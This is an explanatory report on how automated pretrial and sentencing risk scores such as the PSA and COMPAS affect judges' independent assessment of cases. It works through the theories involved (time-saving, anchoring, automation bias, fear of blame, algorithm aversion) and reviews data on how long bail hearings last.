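# How Automated Risk Scores Affect Judges' Independent Assessment of Cases

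## How a risk score reaches the judge and what independent assessment means

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date, face a new arrest or reoffend. Courts obtain it from a risk assessment instrument, which is a questionnaire, formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about the person and the outcomes of past cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), courts in the United States use these scores mostly at the first appearance, a short hearing soon after an arrest, and at sentencing, after a conviction. The score does not bind the judge, who remains responsible for the decision.

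That arrangement depends on the judge weighing the case as well as the score. A judge with dozens of cases in one afternoon may not have time for both, and may find it safer to follow the score than to explain a disagreement with it. Whether this happens depends partly on whether judges jail or release different people once they see scores, and partly on whether they spend less time and attention reading each case. Researchers have studied the first question far more than the second, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

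### From arrest to first appearance

At a first appearance, the judge decides whether an arrested person goes home while the case is pending, and on what conditions. In some counties a magistrate or court commissioner makes this decision. Because the person has not been found guilty, there is broad agreement that courts should avoid jail unless release carries a serious enough risk. The mildest outcome is release on recognizance, a promise to return to court. More restrictive outcomes include regular calls to a supervising officer, electronic monitoring, cash bail and detention. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, a study of three jurisdictions by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, describes judges who make dozens of these decisions in a single session, usually fast and on limited information.

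New Jersey publishes most of its procedure, so it is a good place to follow one case. Suppose the police there arrest Mr. Reed, aged 30, for stealing several thousand dollars' worth of tools. That is an indictable offense, New Jersey's term for a felony. He may get a summons and go home with a court date, or a complaint-warrant and go to the county jail. The jail would hold him for up to 48 hours, and the New Jersey Attorney General's *Directive 2016-6* (2016) explains that the pretrial services program uses this period to prepare its recommendation for the first appearance. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the wait depends on the day and time of arrest, because people facing felony charges stay in jail until a hearing that starts at 1:30 p.m. on weekdays, according to Dane County Pretrial Services.

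The score can matter even before a person is jailed. The New Jersey Attorney General's revised *Directive 2016-6 v2.0* creates a presumption in favor of a complaint-warrant when a person scores 3 or more out of 6 for risk of missing court or of new arrest. The original directive set the threshold at 4. Mr. Reed has a 4 and a 3, so the scores the judge reads at his hearing have already helped put him in jail.

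New Jersey computes those numbers with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial instrument that needs no interview with the defendant. A pretrial officer, the court or agency employee who prepares the assessment, looks up Mr. Reed's record. In San Luis Obispo County, California, officers search one database, CLETS, in every case and another, CJIS, in local cases, according to San Luis Obispo County Probation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2021). The officer enters the answers and software calculates the scores. *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports courts in using the PSA, forbids scoring by hand because people make addition mistakes. In some places the software also fills in some of the answers from court databases. This saves the officer time, but a faulty connection between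 systems can produce a wrong score, a danger that APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* singles out. Where officers supply the answers themselves, APPR requires them to use only the data and definitions in the PSA's official guide and scoring manual.

The software then prints a report for the judge, which in most jurisdictions also goes to the prosecutor and the defense lawyer. The judge and both lawyers could see the results in 20 of the 32 jurisdictions tabulated by Mapping Pretrial Risk, a project that interviewed local agencies. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, the report contains the scores, the answers behind them and suggested release conditions. Kentucky's version of the PSA, however, gives levels such as low, moderate and high instead of numbers, according to a Stanford Law School fact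 sheet (2019). Mapping Pretrial Risk also found courts where the judge gets only a risk level and a recommendation, without the facts behind them. In Alachua County, Florida, an interviewee said in 2019 that the scores are read aloud in open court and that nobody sees them earlier. In Connecticut, pretrial staff presented the recommendation orally, according to a 2017 interview.

These differences affect what a judge can check. A judge or defense lawyer who has the nine answers on paper can notice that a missed court date belongs to somebody else's record, but a judge who only hears the risk level announced can only accept or reject it.

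The rest of the file also varies. It may include the charge, the police account of the arrest and a statement from the victim, and the lawyers can add facts at the hearing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells judges to consider the severity of the charge, information from both lawyers and from victims or witnesses, and the defendant's work, schooling, family and housing. The PSA formula uses almost none of this information, though it does count whether the current offense is violent.

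### How the PSA produces its scores

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, created the PSA in 2013 from about 750,000 usable case records. The instrument uses nine factors, eight about the person's charges and record and one about age. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court (FTA) and new criminal arrest (NCA), and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal arrest (NVCA). Lower scores mean the person is more likely to come to court and avoid arrest.

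Suppose Mr. Reed has one old misdemeanor conviction, for which he served 30 days in jail. He missed a court date last year and another four years ago. He has no pending charge, no felony conviction and no violent conviction. The point values in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give this result, where a dash means that the factor does not count toward that outcome:

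| PSA factor | Mr. Reed | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offense, aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
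| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Result | | Score 4 | Score 3 | No flag |

The last row comes from conversion tables, which turn three or four points into a score of 4 on the FTA scale but 3 on the NCA scale. The violence flag requires at least four points.

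A score of 4 out of 6 corresponds to a lower failure rate than the number suggests. *The New Jersey Pretrial Justice Manual* (2016), by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and two New Jersey partners, gives a 37% rate of missed court for an FTA score of 4 and a 31% rate of new arrest for an NCA score of 3. On those figures, Mr. Reed is more likely than not to appear in court, and also more likely than not to avoid a new arrest. The manual urges defense lawyers to present the scores to the judge as success rates. The rates also differ from place to place. In Dane County, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that actual rates of missed court rose only modestly as the FTA score rose. A judge there who treated a 5 as far worse than a 3 would have overestimated the difference in risk.

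### From score to recommendation

Most courts that use the PSA add a decision-making framework, a local table that turns the scores and the charge into a non-binding recommendation, such as release without bail. The PSA itself does not recommend release or detention. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes Dane County's framework as a deterministic formula, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. The output is either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a person leave jail without paying.

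The November 2024 version of New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. Several steps bypass the grid of scores. A murder charge leads to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores are. A score of 6 on either scale leads to the same preliminary recommendation, as does a violence flag combined with a current violent charge. If no such step applies, the officer finds the cell in the grid where the two scores meet. Later steps raise the recommendation by one level for certain weapons charges and for charges under the No Early Release Act, which covers serious crimes. A final check lowers the strictest recommendations for people the court cannot legally detain.

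None of the special rules applies to Mr. Reed. His scores, FTA 4 and NCA 3, place him in pretrial monitoring level 1, which means release with one phone contact a month. If he had one pending charge and nothing else changed, he would gain one FTA point and three NCA points, so both scores would become 5. The recommendation would then be level 3 with electronic monitoring or home detention, plus a phone contact and a face-to-face meeting every other week. A judge who read only that recommendation would not know that a single answer in a database had raised it from level 1.

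The example also shows that a recommendation combines a prediction with a policy. The PSA's developers estimated the point values from past cases, and local officials chose what a score of 5 should lead to. A judge who departs from the recommendation may fully accept the prediction but disagree with the officials about what to do.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research has since advised courts to replace frameworks of this type. Its slides for Dane County, *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021), recommend a matrix with no detention recommendations, no money bail, no automatic increases based on the charge, and preferably no red or orange cells. Under such a matrix, the judge first decides whether to release the person and only then consults the table for conditions. New Jersey's 2024 framework still has the detention recommendations, the charge-based increases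 and the colors. This difference matters for any comparison between courts, because a New Jersey judge receives a recommendation on both release and conditions, while a judge using the newer matrix receives one only on conditions.

### Sentencing instruments and the formulas behind them

At sentencing, the judge has a conviction to work from and usually a much thicker file. In the federal courts, the main document is a presentence report, which a probation officer writes after an investigation, according to the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product, is the best-known instrument whose scores have reached sentencing judges. Anyone can recompute a PSA score by hand, but the company behind COMPAS publishes little about how it works. COMPAS also takes more labor. Dane County's pretrial agency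 adopted it in 2010 and dropped it in 2012 because of that labor and concerns about racial bias, according to Dane County Pretrial Services' *History of DCPS*.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that most risk instruments in use rest on older statistical methods. The PSA's points appear to be rounded results from logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it uses something close to a weighted sum. Neither resembles a chatbot or a modern machine-learning system. The review identified only one machine-learning instrument in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

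### What independent assessment looks like from outside

Independent assessment means that judges weigh the facts and arguments in a case for themselves and could reach a different result from the score. Researchers cannot observe this weighing directly, so they have to look for signs of it, and each sign is imperfect.

The simplest measure of independent assessment is how long a judge spends on a case. A judge who spends thirty seconds on a file has not read a police report. But the measurement has to include reading before the hearing as well as the hearing itself, and a slow judge may be waiting for an interpreter. A record of which documents the judge opened is more informative than time, and the order in which the judge read them is also useful. A judge who forms a view from the file and then looks at the score can compare the two. This is harder in a court where the score sits on top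 of the file, because the judge sees the number before starting to read.

A judge's written or spoken reasons help show independent assessment when they mention something particular to the defendant, but are weak evidence of it when they repeat the recommendation. In courts that require an explanation only from judges who depart from the recommendation, the available reasons come disproportionately from those judges.

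The clearest sign of independent assessment is that a judge's decisions respond to facts the score omits. Suppose two men have Mr. Reed's exact record, but one missed court last year because he was in the hospital and the other because he had left the state to avoid the case. If a doctor's letter verifies the hospital stay, most people would want the judge to treat the two men differently, yet each receives the same scores, a 4 and a 3. A judge whose decisions never differ across pairs like this is not assessing the cases independently, even if he or she spends a long time on each file.

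Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the same idea in symbols. The instrument's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and past convictions. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts missing from the instrument's data and ε for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner in the dock. The judge's assessment is independent only if U can change the result. Independence does not guarantee a better result, because a judge who responds to U will often respond to ε as well. A judge can also appear independent while counting the same fact twice, for example by seeing Mr. Reed's FTA score of 4 and then becoming stricter still after reading about the missed court dates that the score already counts.

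### Agreement and reliance

Courts can easily count how often judges' decisions match a risk instrument's recommendations, but this agreement rate is a poor measure of the score's influence. Judges and instruments use the same criminal record, so they would often reach the same result even if the judge never saw the score. Reliance is only the agreement that occurs because the judge saw it.

Suppose judges match the recommendation in 70% of cases when they see it, and in 65% of similar cases when staff compute it but don't show it to them. Reliance is then about 5 percentage points, since judges would have matched the recommendation 65% of the time without seeing the score. The subtraction works only if the two sets of cases are alike, which assigning cases by lottery can ensure. The result is also a net figure, so it would still be 5 points if seeing the score moved 8 decisions in every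 100 toward the recommendation and 3 away from it.

Dane County ran such a lottery from 2017 to 2019, showing commissioners the scores and recommendation in a random half of hearings. Danser and colleagues report that, for people with an NCA score of 5, commissioners granted signature bonds in 45% of cases with this information and 58% without it. Because the hearings were chosen at random, the 13-point gap is an effect of showing the information.

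Relying on a score is different from losing independent assessment. A judge may read the whole file, find the score informative and change her decision, which is how the designers hoped judges would use it. Another judge may start skimming the score and the charge instead of reading the police report, yet release and detain the same people as before. Her reliance, measured from decisions, is zero, even though she has nearly stopped reading the cases herself. Only a measure of time spent or documents read would detect that change.

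### Structural pressure

A judge can neglect a file out of laziness or because of structural pressure, which comes from workload, deadlines, rules and accountability and affects any judge in the same position. In principle, one can tell these causes apart by changing one factor at a time. If a new judge takes over the same caseload and soon reads as little as the previous one, the caseload is the more likely cause. If only one judge in the court skims files, the cause is probably that judge.

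Accountability can push judges in only one direction, toward detention. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain and that person commits a crime, the record shows that the judge departed from the recommendation. NACDL's manual, published shortly before New Jersey's new system took effect, predicted that judges might hesitate to depart from recommendations for fear of blame or to avoid the extra paperwork. This prediction came from defense lawyers, who had an interest in the point, and it was not based on measurements.

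Low risk scores and release recommendations can also discourage prosecutors from asking for detention, before the judge has a request to consider. The New Jersey Attorney General's *AG letter asking for bail reform changes* describes a defendant facing several weapons charges who scored 1 on both scales, with no violence flag. The judge released him on his own recognizance, as pretrial services had recommended. The letter argued for stricter rules, so its examples are hardly a fair sample. But the Attorney General admitted that prosecutors never asked for detention in this case and others like it, and cited the low scores and release recommendations as practical obstacles to doing so.

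## Why a score might replace or prompt a judge's own reading of the case

A score could lead a judge to read less of a case file, to read more of it, or to read as much as before but decide differently. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have theories for each possibility. These theories predict different effects on how much time the judge spends, what information she uses and what she decides, so a well-designed study could distinguish between them.

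### Saving time on clear cases

A judge has a fixed session and a fixed number of files, so she can use any time she saves on one file for another. Suppose she has 160 minutes for 40 files, or 4 minutes each. The court then starts supplying scores, and she decides that 2 minutes is enough for each of the 24 files with very low or very high scores. Those files take 48 minutes, which leaves 112 minutes for the 16 files with middle scores, or 7 minutes each.

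The judge's total reading time has not changed, so a researcher who timed only the whole session would find no effect. Timing only the 24 clear files would lead a researcher to conclude that she had partly stopped reading.

The extra time for the middle files depends on the court not adding files to her session. If the court notices that the clear files go quickly and lists 60 files in the same 160 minutes, in the same proportions, then the 36 clear files take 72 minutes and the 24 middle files share the remaining 88. Each middle file gets about 3.7 minutes, less than before she had the scores.

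| Files in the session | Scores available | Minutes per clear file | Minutes per middle file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| 60 | No | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 60 | Yes | 2 | 3.7 |

The break-even point is about 57 files. The table also shows how two honest studies could disagree. One that compared the court before and after the change (first and last rows) would find that judges spent less time on every file, while one that compared judges with and without scores at the new caseload (last two rows) would find that judges with scores spent a minute more on each of the middle files.

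Whether 2 minutes is enough depends on what the file contains, and the score is a poor guide to that. A defendant who has missed court several times gets a high score for the risk of missing court again, and his file is also the most likely to contain a doctor's letter or some other explanation. A judge who skims the files with extreme scores will miss some of these explanations. If this theory is right, facts outside the instrument should affect decisions less in clear cases and more in middle cases. The two changes could cancel out in the court's overall detention rate. The effect should also shrink when the judge has more time.

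*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) reports an experiment in which people solved a series of combinatorial puzzles under time pressure. A model that combined each person's preferences with a limit on how much information they could process fitted their choices well, and those choices shifted gradually as the limit tightened. If reading a file works the same way, cutting a judge's time from 4 minutes to 2 would make her decisions somewhat less sensitive to the file, but she would not suddenly stop assessing it. This may well not hold for judges, since a bail file is not much like a puzzle.

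The theory also assumes that judges read closely before they had scores, and there is reason to doubt this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants, and Dhami found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. If these results are typical, a score may replace one shortcut with another. But they do not prove that judges read only two things, because a judge could read the whole file and still make decisions that fit a two-factor rule if the other facts rarely changed her mind.

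### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in jurors and professional judges, and a study of court records that also found it. A judge who sees Mr. Reed's score of 4 out of 6 for missing court before anything else might start from a risk of about two in three instead of the New Jersey manual's 37%, then lower her estimate too little as she reads about his job and family.

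A judge who reads every page of the file may still anchor on the risk score, ending up too close to the number she started with, so timing her would not reveal this. Her decisions alone are also hard to interpret, because the score contains real information and a sensible judge should move toward it to some extent. The best test is to vary whether she sees the score before or after the file. The order should not affect a judge who only weighs the evidence, so if her decision is closer to the score when she sees it first, the difference is anchoring. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, cite two experiments with this pattern, one of them on medical images.

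Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking other available information. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a judge might not look for threats in the police account because the report has no violence flag. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A judge might accept a high score even though the file shows that the missed court dates counted in it belong to another man with the same name.

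This theory predicts that judges will open fewer documents once they have a score, and that mistakes in the score will pass into their decisions. Researchers could test it by giving judges a score that the file contradicts and counting how many notice. They would also need to vary the time available, because a judge who skims only when rushed should catch the mistake given more time, while a judge with automation bias may still miss it. Green, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

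The bias might also grow over the years, because people can lose a skill when a machine takes over part of the task. However, the little evidence from courts suggests the opposite. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which a sentencing instrument's recommendations became less influential over time.

### Blame and the cost of departing

A judge can also read the whole file, conclude that the recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway. The victim, the police and the newspapers can see her mistake if she releases a man who then commits a robbery, but nobody can see it if she jails a man who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, because he was never released.

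Judges faced this imbalance long before risk scores, though a bad release looks worse when the record shows that the judge departed from the score. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, formal evaluators of judges examine their reasoning and are supposed to disregard how a case turned out. But the evaluators often know the outcome, and they may judge the reasoning more harshly because of it.

A low score can also protect the judge, because she can defend a release that went badly by pointing to the recommendation to release. The risk of blame should therefore push judges toward detention when the recommendation is strict, and may push them toward release when it is lenient. Albright's study of bail decisions, which McLaughlin and Spiess cite, found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

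McLaughlin and Spiess express the idea as a model. Let J be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, and F the cost of releasing someone who misses court or commits a crime. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible releases a defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than

J / (J + F).

If the two costs are equal, she releases anyone whose risk is 50% or less. Now suppose that she suffers an extra personal cost, D, whenever she releases someone against a recommendation to jail and it goes badly. Her threshold in those cases becomes

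J / (J + F + D).

If D, J and F are equal, the threshold for jailing falls to 33%. Suppose the judge reads the file, takes the recommendation into account as evidence, and puts a defendant's risk at 40%. She would release him without the extra cost D, but with it she jails him. Her estimate of his risk is the same in both cases, so this effect is different from learning something from the score.

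The penalty for departing from a recommendation need not come from other people. Psychologists have found that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, with both measured from some reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if a judge uses the recommendation as that reference point, the judge will behave as though departures carried a penalty. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, D equals F, as in the example above. Fear of blame should fade if nobody else could ever learn what the recommendation was, but loss aversion should remain, which suggests a way to separate the two causes.

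They also use an example to show how a judge's fear of blame can lead to more mistakes. The judge and the algorithm each have half of the evidence, in the form of a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant will fail if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge without a recommendation decides wrongly in 25% of cases. If the algorithm recommends jail whenever its number is above one half, and she treats the recommendation purely as evidence, her error rate drops to 12.5%. If she is so afraid of blame that she almost never releases anyone against a recommendation to jail, her error rate is about 19%. If she follows every recommendation, it is 25% again, because the algorithm's half of the evidence has replaced her own. In the model, a recommendation can be worse than none when the algorithm has much less information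 than the judge.

In this model, the judge gets her information without spending time or effort, so the model doesn't directly predict how long she reads. It does imply that judges with less experience, or less information about a case, will rely more on the recommendation, which should include judges who have had to rush. A judge who expects to follow nearly every recommendation to jail also has little reason to keep reading the files that carry one.

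McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty that the judge faces for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not it turns out badly. For example, a court might require a written explanation each time. A judge may then follow a recommendation she is certain is wrong, simply to avoid the paperwork. If only bad outcomes were penalized, she would depart from it because she would expect no penalty.

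Following the recommendation more often is harmful in the main model because the judge and the designer want the same thing. But if a judge jails people far more readily than the law calls for, pressure to follow a release recommendation could improve her decisions, even though she would use less of what she knows.

The remedy suggested in the model is to recommend jail less often, or to give no recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. Removing the recommendation but leaving the score may not be enough, since a judge can treat a high score as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore also consider withholding middle scores. In the time-budget example, the judge reads the files with middle scores most carefully, so she would lose little without those scores. But she would have to know that a missing score means a middle score, or she could not tell which files to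 read quickly.

### Green's doubts about human oversight

Governments often answer worries about risk scores by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green examined 41 policies and official documents that rely on this answer. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies cause harm by making flawed tools seem safe and shifting the blame for mistakes onto the person using the tool.

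Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one. Agencies adopt an algorithm because they think it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its errors. When a judge disagrees with a score, she has to work out whether she has noticed something the score doesn't account for or is making the kind of mistake the algorithm was supposed to prevent. Explanations of how the algorithm works may not help her, because studies Green cites found that they can increase people's trust even in wrong answers.

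Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because scores are pointless if they can never change a sentence, and if they can, the judge's discretion has not prevented their influence. This is a fair criticism of the court but a weaker argument against human oversight in general, because a judge can read the file, let the score change her mind in some cases and reject it in others.

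Green's evidence suggests that people sometimes trust automated outputs too much and sometimes reject them. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were, which looks like automation bias. American judges often reject recommendations, in many cases jailing people they were advised to release. Green counts both as failures because he considers people bad at telling which outputs are wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find that judges often depart from recommendations, but they conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on scores or use them as shortcuts.

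Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have the better case on the narrow question of whether judges obey the score, because a judge who often departs from it is clearly not following it blindly. But her departures do not show how much of the file she read. She could reject every recommendation to release defendants charged with gun offenses after reading only the charge.

Green also claims that a score can affect judges who do not defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight compared with other considerations, and they may not have noticed doing so. In a real bail hearing, a judge might then give less weight to the fact that a defendant would lose his job in jail, even if the judge read the whole file and spent as long on it as before.

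### Interrupting a hunch

A score could instead make a judge read more. Legal scholars have long argued over whether judges apply the law methodically or follow a hunch and justify it afterwards. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) combines the two views in an intuitive-override model, in which judges usually start with a quick intuitive judgment and sometimes stop to check and override it. Guthrie and colleagues describe these snap judgments as surprisingly accurate but say they can lead to wrong decisions.

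Judges took a three-question test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. ABA Journal's *Judges They're Just Like Us* reports that 15% of them got all three right and 31% got all three wrong, which put them below Harvard students and above University of Michigan students. This shows that judges, like other educated people, often go with their first answer. The test doesn't measure how often they do so with a real defendant, but a later review, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), also concludes that judges rely heavily on intuition when deciding cases.

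DeMichele and colleagues apply the model to the PSA. A new judge has to work through the rules slowly. With experience, most of this becomes automatic, which makes her faster but also leaves more room for stereotypes, such as those about young Black men. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could act as a "cognitive speed bump" that makes her stop and reconsider.

A score might correct a judge's hunch based on the current charge. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as risky when the charge was serious. Suppose a judge is about to release a woman arrested for shoplifting, then sees that she has a risk score of 6 for missing court. The judge opens her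 criminal record and finds five missed court dates. The judge may detain her, order a phone reminder before each hearing, or discover that all five dates fell during one stay in a psychiatric hospital and release her as planned.

In this model, a judge reads more when the score surprises her. The theory about saving time predicts that extreme scores will always get less attention, whereas this model predicts that an extreme score will get more attention if it conflicts with the judge's hunch. A study could test this by asking judges for a first impression, showing them the score and then measuring how long they continue reading. Agreement rates would be a poor test, because a judge who reads further may return to her original decision for better reasons.

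DeMichele and colleagues describe the PSA's violence flag as a signal that the judge should review the case more carefully before deciding on release. In New Jersey, though, the flag can trigger a recommendation against release, so the judge receives a conclusion as well as a warning.

DeMichele and colleagues used the model to interpret interviews but did not test it. The model also requires the judge to have a hunch before she sees the score. If the score is on top of the file, she has no hunch yet for it to interrupt, and the score may become her hunch. The same score could therefore anchor one judge and prompt another to reconsider, depending on when each sees it. A judge with 2 minutes per file may also notice that the score conflicts with her hunch but have no time to look into it.

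### Disregarding the score

Some judges may ignore the score. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion in 2015 as people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would serve them better than their own judgment. Green also cites studies in which people discounted accurate advice.

Judges' aversion to scores they have seen err could be lopsided. A judge hears about it when a person with a low score is released and commits a serious crime, but when a person with a high score is jailed, she never learns whether the prediction was wrong. Judging from this experience, she would come to distrust low scores much more than high ones, and would depart from the scores mostly by detaining people rated low risk. Fear of blame would produce the same pattern, so the direction of departures alone cannot show which explanation is right. Their timing might,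 because aversion should increase after a judge has seen a low-scoring defendant commit a crime on release.

Judges may be less averse to algorithms than people in other settings. In a 2018 follow-up article, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly, and a judge is always free to reach a different result. A judge who sets a score aside isn't necessarily averse to algorithms, since she may know something about the defendant that the instrument omits. To call her departure a mistake, researchers would need evidence that following the score would have led to a better outcome.

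A judge who ignores scores should spend the same time on each case with or without them, and her reliance on them should be close to zero, even if her agreement rate is high. She may still not be assessing cases independently, because she could be granting whatever the prosecutor asks for, as the judges in Ebbesen and Konecni's study appeared to do decades before the PSA existed.

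## How long judges spend on a case, with and without scores

In courts with timing data for first appearances, a typical hearing lasts a few minutes. The timings cover only the hearing, not any reading the judge did beforehand. None of them compares judges who had a risk score with judges who did not.

### Hearings timed in court

In *Pretrial Detention and Bail*, Stevenson and Mayson (2017) say that American bail hearings commonly last only a few minutes, but they give no measurements. More specific figures exist for Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and for several Illinois counties.

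The Harris County figure comes from a federal lawsuit over misdemeanor bail. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) cites the court's account of sessions in which up to 45 people had video hearings one after another. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, a writer for The American Prospect watched ten sessions of bond court, as Illinois then called its bail hearings. For *Estimating the Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act*, Stemen, Stemen and colleagues timed hearings by video link in Cook and three other Illinois counties in June and July 2022.

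| Place and date | Hearings | Length of hearing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris County, before a 2017 ruling | Not given | 1 to 2 minutes | Smith |
| Cook County, before cash bail ended | 276 | Average 22 seconds with a public defender, 166 seconds with a private attorney | The American Prospect |
| Cook County, 2022 | 54 | Median 4 minutes | Stemen and colleagues |
| Lake County, 2022 | 26 | Median 5 minutes | Stemen and colleagues |
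| Winnebago County, 2022 | 35 | Median 5.5 minutes | Stemen and colleagues |
| McLean County, 2022 | 33 | Median 3 minutes | Stemen and colleagues |

The Cook County figures do not show that hearings grew longer. The magazine's writer counted the time each defendant spent in front of the judge, which may be less than the whole hearing. The gap between 22 and 166 seconds also suggests that length depends heavily on how much the lawyer says, which is different from how closely the judge pays attention.

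In 2022, a Cook County hearing lasted 4 minutes. The judge asked for the defendant's name, checked whether he had a lawyer and read the charges. A pretrial officer then read out the PSA scores, the prosecutor described the arrest and criminal record, and the defense lawyer responded. The judge then summed up, announced the bond and gave the next court date. This left the judge very little time to read or think. Reading the scores aloud also makes the hearing slightly longer, regardless of how the scores affect the judge's preparation.

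McLean County had the shortest hearings, and someone mentioned the PSA score in only 5 of its 33 cases. In the other three counties, someone read the score aloud in nearly every case, and the median hearing was 1 to 2.5 minutes longer. These figures don't show that the scores caused the difference, because the counties' hearings differed in many other ways, the samples were small, and McLean's judges may have had the score on paper.

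### Illinois before and after the Pretrial Fairness Act

On September 18, 2023, the Pretrial Fairness Act abolished cash bail in Illinois and ruled out pretrial detention in many cases. Where prosecutors can still ask for detention, the Act set new rules for the hearing and the evidence. In *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin report on 1,008 hearings that observers timed between that date and the end of the year. The hearings were in eight counties, including the four from 2022, with 78% in Cook County.

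In the four counties with data from both periods, median hearing length was about 4 to 6 minutes before the Act and 4 to 7 minutes after it. The 2022 report gives a median of 3 minutes for McLean County, slightly below the pre-Act range. Hearings about release conditions stayed short, and the lawyers often agreed on the outcome. Detention hearings had a median length of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county, and a few lasted close to an hour.

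The median length of a hearing can stay the same or fall while the total time spent on hearings rises sharply. Suppose a court holds 100 hearings of 5 minutes each, which takes 500 minutes. After a change in the law, it holds 70 hearings on release conditions, which take 4 minutes each, and 30 detention hearings, which take 20 minutes each. The median falls to 4 minutes, but the total rises to 880 minutes.

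Some of the apparent increase in the length of detention hearings may not be new. In 2022, observers saw six cases in which prosecutors asked the judge to deny bail altogether, and those hearings had a median length of 13 minutes. Six cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that judges already spent longer when asked to keep someone in jail. The 2022 hearings also took place by video, while the later observers sat in the courtroom. That difference probably mattered little, because the *Resources and Practices Time Study* (2024) from the Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office found very similar average times for remote and in-person hearings.

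The Illinois comparison tests a change in the law rather than the introduction of a score, because judges in these counties already had the PSA in 2022 and the Act did not remove it. The Act only barred judges from denying release on the basis of a risk assessment alone.

The comparison still bears on structural pressure, because it suggests that the time judges spend on a case depends on what the law requires of them. Before the Act, judges in the four counties announced between 49% and 88% of bond decisions without giving a reason. Afterwards they rarely omitted reasons, and never did so when detention was at issue. In Cook County, judges who explained their decisions before the Act most often mentioned risk scores and whether the defendant was on probation or parole. After the Act, they more often discussed facts that the lawyers had raised. Similar judges with similar scores available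 spent more time on detention cases, and gave more individual reasons, once the law required a proper hearing.

### Reading time

Researchers do not appear to have published any study that timed judges reading case files with and without a risk score. One may exist in a court's internal records, since courts often evaluate the instruments they try out.

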